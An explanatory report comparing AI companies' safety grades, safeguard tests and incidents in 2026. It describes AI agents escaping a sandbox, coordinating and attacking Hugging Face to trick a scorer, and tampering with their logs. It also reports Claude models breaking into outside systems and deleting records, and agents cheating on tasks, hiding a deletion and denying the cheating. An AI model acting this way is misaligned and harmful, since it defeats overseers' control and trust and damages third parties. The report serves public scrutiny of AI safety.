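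Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it can't fairly be accused of hiding the danger from them. But the signers complain that Anthropic races despite the danger, and warning investors is no defense against that complaint.

Amodei defends the weaker pledges by saying the company needed flexibility. A sympathetic outsider might add that people running a new kind of company will sometimes have to change their minds, and that a reversal doesn't prove they were insincere before. That is a fair answer to an accusation of deceit, but the public is still left with a weaker promise.

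### Safer than the competition

Nate Soares, who signed the statement, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) under his online name. In it he disputes the idea that a company can justify building dangerous AI by being more careful than its rivals.

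Soares starts by noting that the leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They build them anyway, arguing that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that is moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to "do everything in your power to change the circumstances".

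A ferry captain who thinks his boat may sink might keep sailing because the only other ferry is in worse repair. His passengers may be better off with him, but he still owes them a plain warning and should press the harbour authorities to stop both boats. The other ferry's condition doesn't excuse him if he tells his passengers that the crossing will probably be fine.

Soares thinks Amodei has failed to give that warning. In September 2026 the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject, and that he came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

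This is a version of claim (a) that takes its standard from the beliefs of a company's own leaders. Its advantage is that Soares doesn't need to prove that AI is dangerous, only that the leaders think it is. But the argument doesn't apply to an executive who sincerely dismisses the danger, so Anthropic comes off worse for having been relatively frank. Critics can call such an executive negligent instead, but then they have to show that the danger is real.

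The duty to do "everything in your power" is also very demanding. Anthropic has supported state laws and Amodei has called for slower development, both attempts to change the circumstances. But almost any company could do more, so it is hard to say when one has done enough. The complaint about the interview is easier to judge, because Amodei could have answered the question.

### Coxon's resignation

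Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon thought both companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days.

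Stanciuc stresses that Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first" because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

Claim (c) is that if each company thinks it is the only responsible one, each has a reason to keep racing, and their good intentions make the race harder to stop. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing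 ahead.

Coxon is a better witness to the mood at these companies than to Anthropic's conduct. He had been there only four months and didn't work on alignment. He left two months before he would have received his first equity, which suggests he was sincere. He also still had equity in OpenAI, so he had a financial reason not to criticise it.

Other insiders backed him up. Hubinger replied that he was correct, and two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the moment called for "extreme caution".

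Amodei agreed too, up to a point, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But when Cooper interviewed him, he insisted that Coxon had not primarily been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Soares notes that Coxon disavowed that reading almost immediately. The posts support Coxon, since he named both companies in the first one and described Anthropic's reasoning in another. Amodei could point out that Coxon had reported no lapse at Anthropic. But his reading would turn a complaint about the race into a complaint about his rivals, and so into an argument for Anthropic.

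They also want different remedies. Coxon wrote that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that the final stage "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". In November Coxon joined more than a hundred people outside Anthropic's headquarters in a protest demanding a ban on AI systems building more powerful AI on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo reads the essay, Anthropic would decide its own pace and invite evaluators to watch.

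Coxon's argument is weaker as a case against private companies in particular, because governments compete too. If the United States ran its own laboratory to compete with a Chinese state laboratory, the staff of both might feel the same pressure to cut corners. The argument better supports rules that bind every competitor, whoever owns them. It also depends on competition making careful companies less cautious, which one researcher's impressions can't establish.

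### The best available, and still inadequate

Mowshowitz thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He credits Anthropic with bold stands, a unique governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers even that culture inadequate.

He thinks how badly Anthropic falls short depends on how hard AI safety is. If it mainly requires competent operations and people who care about the future, Anthropic has faults but could probably fix them. If it requires much more than that, "things look rather grim for everyone". He therefore accepts something close to claim (a) about the companies today, but leaves open whether one of them could meet the standard later.

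People who hold this view can advise a researcher or a customer to choose Anthropic over its rivals, and still advise a legislator not to leave the company to manage catastrophic risk on its own.

CA23 reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. It would then develop much more powerful AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from other AI projects. CA23 grants that this is one of very few fully laid-out plans for a very hard problem, and might even be the best if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. CA23 also considers Anthropic's models "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", meaning that they misbehave less in ordinary ways.

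But the plan needs a lead, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead time to use. On this account, Anthropic is better than OpenAI in some respects but still falls short because its rivals are too close behind. CA23's case against Anthropic therefore combines an absolute standard with competitive pressure.

Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, doubts that being the best of the AI companies counts for much. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), he argues that the company seeks power as long as it can still be seen as good, or at least no worse than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He compares its defenders to people who justified the American invasion of Iraq by pointing out that Saddam Hussein's regime was worse. He also faults OpenAI and Google, whose talk of benefiting everyone he finds just as vague.

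Vendrov accepts that Anthropic has made serious sacrifices and that many of its staff sincerely want to do good. But if the company makes those sacrifices partly to protect its image, including its image of itself, they are weaker evidence of what it will do when nobody is watching. This supports claim (d) and counts against judging each company by its sacrifices. However, this is Vendrov's interpretation of Anthropic's motives, and a company that meant what it said could make the same sacrifices.

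## How far apart the companies are in ratings and tests

Both sides of this dispute rely on claims about how much the companies differ. Several organisations have tried to measure this, some by grading what companies do and publish, and others by testing their models.

### Grading the companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute collected public documents, news reports, benchmark results and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the nine companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The Institute turned the letter grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. One domain, existential safety, covers how well a company is preparing for AI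 that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Three companies score above 2, Meta scores noticeably lower, and the other five score below 1. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but it is only a C+.

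Three of the nine companies pass if the pass mark is a C (Google DeepMind only just), and none passes if it is a B. The middle company, Z.ai, has a D-, so the typical company fails either way. The Institute itself considers even the strongest companies far from adequate.

Anthropic's biggest lead over OpenAI is in governance, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI has a C. In risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+, though the Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead.

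The Institute let reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, so one strict reviewer could affect the order. If one of seven reviewers had marked a company a whole letter lower in every domain, its overall score would have dropped by about 0.14, enough to put Z.ai behind Alibaba but not Anthropic behind OpenAI. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, works. If anything, that makes Anthropic's first place slightly more convincing.

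The choice of indicators probably makes the companies look further apart than they are. The Institute focused on practices where it could find meaningful differences. It left out spending on the security of model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. The index would not show whether all nine companies protect their models badly.

### Grading the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed only safety frameworks, scoring twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

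They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion. So most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals, which is a good argument for paying attention to differences. But even this company would miss nearly half the marks, because on some criteria nobody does well. For example, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept.

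The companies differ more in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk. Three others scored 25% because they mention a similar role, and the remaining eight scored 0%.

This study scored what the companies' safety frameworks promise, not what the companies do, so a company can do well with a good framework that it ignores. The study is also not fully independent of the *AI Safety Index*. The Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI, although its own reviewers did the grading. Given this overlap, it isn't surprising that Anthropic came first in both.

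OpenAI came first in a study of a different set of promises. In 2023 the White House began persuading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored 83%, while the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies got zero. Some of those eleven may have had decent security but chosen not to describe it.

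### Testing safeguards

Outsiders can test a released model without relying on its developer's claims. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI ran the same automated tests on all four and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It counted help as reliable if the model complied with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

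FAR.AI found no reliable way past the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models, but many ways past those of Gemini and Grok, with Grok the weakest. The cost of getting past them varied more than a hundredfold. The true gap may be wider, because the figure for the two strongest models is an estimate of the least an attacker would need to spend.

FAR.AI also found that every weakness had a known defence that other developers were already using. Google and xAI could therefore have had much stronger safeguards without any scientific breakthrough, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't excuse them. This is some of the best evidence for judging companies one by one.

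But strong safeguards on one model protect the public less than the gap suggests, because an attacker who fails with Claude can try Grok. FAR.AI also cautions that its results apply to low-effort attacks. An expert would find more weaknesses, and a model that passed these tests could fail others.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has compared newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One measure is the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

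On this evidence, Google is still behind OpenAI by a factor of two to four. It is hard to say how far Google has caught up since July, because a chance of success per attempt can't be compared with a cost. An attacker can also keep trying, and Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

### Testing refusals

The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index of its own on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score combines five evaluations and rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model can't come first by refusing everything.

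The ranking can depend on how much weight each part gets. In a hypothetical case, one model refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. The first ranks as safer if only refusals count, but if refusals count twice as much as helpful answers, it scores about 85 and the second about 92. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight, but a company with very strict safeguards, like Anthropic's on biology, could still lose points for them.

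Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters, since a malicious user could do the same. This is a fair way to measure the danger, but it means a gap between Claude and an open-weight model partly reflects the decision to publish the weights, not only how carefully the developer trained the model.

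Open-weight models also differ widely from one another. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, tested 15 of them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It gave every model 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 44.2% for a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

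If a single compliant answer out of five counts as a failure, the average rises to 28.8%. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. Arena has not yet tested closed models this way, so these results can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models would do better.

### Testing for cheating

Gray Swan also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan asked an agent to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

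The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models and from 16.6% to 44.1% for four open-weight models. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Small differences in this test mean little. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost exactly what the two Claude models got. If Gray Swan had chosen one more scenario in which they cheated, their scores might have doubled. Running each scenario five times doesn't make the scores depend much less on which scenarios were chosen, because a model will tend to do the same thing each time.

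Statisticians call a difference significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. For Opus 5.5, Gray Swan's margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% is just above that range, but it has a margin of error too, so Gemini may not be worse. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. A ranking of twenty models can look precise even when the test can only separate them into a few groups.

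The results also depend on the tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. So a score of 0.8% on Gray Swan's tasks doesn't mean a model will rarely cheat on other tasks.

### Where the rankings agree

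Four companies appear in the *AI Safety Index* and in both FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests. The cheating rates in the table are for each company's latest model in Gray Swan's results.

| Company | Overall grade | Framework grade | Safeguards, July 2026 | Cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | No reliable way past them | 4.1% (Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | No reliable way past them | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
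| Google DeepMind | C | C | Many ways past them | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | F | D | Many ways past them, weakest of the four | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic and OpenAI do better than xAI on every comparison here. The comparisons use different methods and mostly different evidence, so the gap is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one ranking. The order of Anthropic and OpenAI is much less certain. Anthropic scores better on frameworks and governance, while OpenAI scores better on cheating and on keeping the White House commitments.

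Google DeepMind's position changes most between the index and the tests. It ranks third of nine in the index, and reviewers praised its framework for matching security measures to levels of risk. But FAR.AI found its model's safeguards far weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and closer to those of xAI, which has an F overall.

One explanation is that a framework mainly sets out how a company will make decisions. Google can have a sensible procedure for choosing safeguards and still choose weak ones. FAR.AI notes that labs have usually described their safeguards by comparing a new model with their own previous one. A company that does this can report steady progress without realising how far it is behind its rivals.

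The index includes some tests of models, but reviewers said that passing them showed only "basic functionality". These tests also differ from a determined attempt to get round a model's safeguards. FAR.AI's result is better evidence than Google's place in the index of whether a terrorist could misuse Gemini. The index placing is more useful for judging whether Google would delay a dangerous model, though neither source provides much evidence of how the company would behave under pressure.

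Models from the same company can also differ more than the companies do. Cheating rates for Google's models run from 8.0% to 62.8%. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Whether Anthropic's models cheat less than Google's therefore depends on which models are compared.

A model can also do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second in Arena's test of dangerous requests, but Moonshot was among the companies whose open-weight models cheated most in Gray Swan's test, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newest models do worse than the leaders on cheating but were among the best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

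### How much outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the safeguards on released models fairly well, but it is much harder for them to check what happens inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute admits that relying on companies' disclosures makes it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them.

The five companies that answered the index's survey took its top five places. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer questions about safety. But reviewers could give credit only for practices they knew about, so not answering probably lowered the scores of xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

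Openness can also count against a company. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models, and it revealed that the testing finished "after some period of broad internal use". The Institute then recommended that OpenAI check for these risks earlier. The other companies may do no better, but they haven't disclosed enough to draw the same criticism.

According to the Institute, almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers. Other companies disclose little about whether testers can publish their findings. Reviewers wrote that Anthropic has "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", although its framework promises outside reviews. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the independent evaluations Anthropic allows will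 lead to meaningful oversight.

A test can be useful even if the company being tested pays for it. Most large companies pay the accountants who audit them, but the law requires those audits and punishes accountants who approve false accounts. AI developers, by contrast, can mostly choose whether to be tested, and they may not invite back a tester who embarrasses them.

Testers who charge nothing can have financial ties too. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, and it received no money from AI companies in 2025. But 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor control over its findings. Still, a donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would lose money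 if a damaging report hurt the company, and Transluce's staff presumably know this.

The blogger Joe Bak-Coleman thinks such ties are common. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looks at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that campaigns for independent testing. Many members depend on money from the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, and staff move between the members and the AI companies. The head of one member, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

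Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment check in the Forum's independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore assess a company while hoping to work there. The standard also can't stop a company from rewarding a lenient tester with future access.

These are good reasons to want stricter rules, but they aren't evidence that any particular result is wrong. Bak-Coleman is also hostile to the whole field and calls the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank claims". If money from Anthropic's employees were distorting the comparisons, Anthropic should beat OpenAI in most of them, but it doesn't do so in the tests of models. A bias in favour of both companies over the rest is harder to rule out. Gray Swan, which found that both cheat less than their rivals, funds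 its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Testing each other's models

Rival companies could avoid some of these problems by testing each other's models, since they have the skill to find weaknesses and little reason to hide them. In September 2026 The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to such an arrangement earlier in the year. Their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's models for flaws and dangers. The companies dropped the idea after the talks had reached the contracts stage, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

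Outsiders would have learned less from the agreement than its name suggests. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻, each company would have had access only to models that the other already sold, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Organisations such as FAR.AI already test released models. Outsiders know much less about models that a company is still training or using only internally, and the draft agreement didn't cover those.

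It would also have covered only two companies, both of which already do well in outside tests. The public would have gained more from a thorough test of Grok. Someone would also need to check a rival's findings, because OpenAI could win customers by exaggerating a flaw in Claude.

Ehsan argues that the failure shows a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One abandoned deal is weak evidence for such a general claim, and OpenAI was still talking about cooperation in mid-September, when Claims Journal published *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But the episode shows how little outsiders can rely on such agreements, since even the two companies with the best test results didn't complete a deal on models that anyone could already buy.

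### Safety-washing and the largest risks

One reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for. The Future of Life Institute adds that this leaves them open to the accusation that they are safety-washing, "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are "marginal" for the largest risks.

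That seems right about loss of control over future systems much more capable than today's. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three got higher grades than the others only because they had done more relevant research and supported outside researchers more. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Research may eventually help Anthropic find a better plan. But if Anthropic and Mistral both built superintelligence tomorrow, the difference between a D+ and an F might not matter much.

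The remark is much less convincing about misuse. A biological attack could kill an enormous number of people, and FAR.AI found that some models' safeguards would cost an attacker over a hundred times as much to get past as others'. It is harder to say how many lives such a large difference might save, partly because no company had tested the flagship models in the index with human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model actually helps people to cause harm.

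Cheating is a harder case. Gray Swan counts it as a loss-of-control risk, and Faisal mentions Anthropic's August 2026 research, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A developer that trains its models not to cheat may therefore be reducing a real danger. But cheating on a storage task is very different from escaping human control, and a low rate of cheating today may rise as models become more capable.

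A company can honestly advertise some of these differences. Anthropic has good grounds for saying that Claude Fable 5 is much harder to misuse than Grok 4.5, and OpenAI can say the same of GPT-5.6 Sol. But either company would be safety-washing if it used those results to persuade investors or governments that it could control superintelligence.

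## Whether incidents and conduct follow the ratings

If the ratings are accurate, companies with better grades should have better records. The *AI Safety Index* stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so earlier events may already have influenced the grades. Later events are a fairer test, and the summer of 2026 went badly for the two top-rated companies.

A company's record can show how often its systems fail, how severe the failures are, and how well the company responds. These don't always go together. A company may have one severe failure and respond well, or have hundreds of minor ones that it ignores.

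### xAI

In late December 2025, users of X, xAI's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok replied in public with pictures of real women, and some children, in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. Even if the estimate is several times too high, Grok produced hundreds of thousands of sexualised images in that time.

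Musk at first joked about the trend and later said he knew of no naked images of minors. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tool on the site to paying subscribers, who could still make the pictures. X said only several days later that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

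The fix can't have required much research, since X announced it within about two weeks of the outcry. That fits xAI's F, although the reviewers gave the grade after the scandal and presumably had it in mind.

### OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked them to solve problems from a hacking benchmark, and had left off the safeguards it puts on its products to measure the agents' full skill. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw.

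OpenAI at first said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems properly. About 1,200 of them had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 joined the attack. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

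The known damage was modest by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models. OpenAI's agents also got into four accounts on other services.

OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind the attack on 20 July and publicly took responsibility a day later. It has since conceded that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

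OpenAI then accepted delays and higher computing costs. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and restored that access gradually. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Under the new monitoring rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert should stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

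Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI paused even though it had the lower grade of the two, but it had an extra reason to, because Astra might reach the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework.

The new controls soon proved inadequate. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause became public while the company was disclosing other incidents from the summer. Its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website, Axios reported. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US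 government sites*, adds that agents took already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline setup for training and testing. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the setup, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. It is much better for a company to find such weaknesses itself. But the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume.

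OpenAI's other well-known case involves an ordinary product, ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam got around its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use. It has admitted that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it added parental controls a month after the lawsuit. If the allegations are true, this failure did far more harm than the attack on Hugging Face and involved much less advanced technology.

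### Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI took responsibility, Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar incidents and quickly found some. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, connected to the internet.

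Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude believed its targets were part of the exercise. It drew a contrast with OpenAI, whose models had forced their way out. It was also cautiously optimistic, partly because its newest model had stopped when it realised a target was real.

Anthropic later took back a good deal of this in a much longer assessment. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. It kept stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased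 towards whatever let it continue.

The other cases also look worse in the later assessment. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The first account mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, and the later one adds that the model deleted records. The newest model had stopped of its own accord, but it continued the attack in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now thinks it may have been luck that the model stopped the first time.

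In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic's first search missed it. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then scanned about 481 million more and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic took about seven months to notice its earliest break-in, compared with one week for OpenAI, and it might have taken longer without OpenAI's disclosure. It acted quickly once it knew. It identified the first three incidents on 24 July, notified the two organisations it could reach on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. Neither organisation had noticed the intrusion.

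Anthropic's correction is more detailed and more damaging than anything outsiders could have forced it to disclose. Anthropic also agreed to give METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. However, a milder account became public first, and Anthropic gave that account to Congress in a letter it later corrected.

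It is hard to say whose incident was worse. Claude always acted alone and never tried to hide what it had done, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other and covered their tracks. But Anthropic's models broke into more organisations. One comparison is nearly like-for-like, because Irregular tested both companies' models. OpenAI reports that the same kind of misconfiguration let its models onto the public internet, in a test where the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. One of Anthropic's cases began the same way. Irregular told OpenAI about this incident on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular about its own, so OpenAI may have learned of it because Anthropic had looked for incidents.

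Another comparison is less favorable to Anthropic. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested both companies' models on cyber tasks, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Mythos 5 and only two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Having a single tester helps the comparison, but the count means little without the number of times each model ran. Anthropic's own tests suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

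The most serious allegation against any of the companies also involves Anthropic. On the first day of the war in Iran, a missile strike on a school in Minab killed around 120 girls. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, relays a *Washington Post* report that linked Anthropic's system to the campaign. A link to the campaign is much weaker than evidence that Claude helped select the school. Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

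He is right about the red lines. The two restrictions Anthropic defended against the Pentagon cover fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so they allow AI to suggest targets to a person. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the *AI Safety Index*, objects that the company's limits apply to uses rather than outcomes. If the chief executive can't find out whether his product contributed to a disaster, the company can't learn from it either. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work but still ranked the company first.

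### Google DeepMind

The best-known complaints against Google concern chatbots and military work. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the start-up Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of Character.AI's chatbots. Google had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology, but denied any part in designing or running the chatbot. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families.

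In a lawsuit filed in March 2026, Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's own product, Gemini, fed his adult son's delusions and encouraged him to kill himself. Google replied that Gemini had told the man it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. The case closely resembles the Raine case, including the defence that the safeguards were present and working. Neither case gives much reason to rank Google above or below OpenAI.

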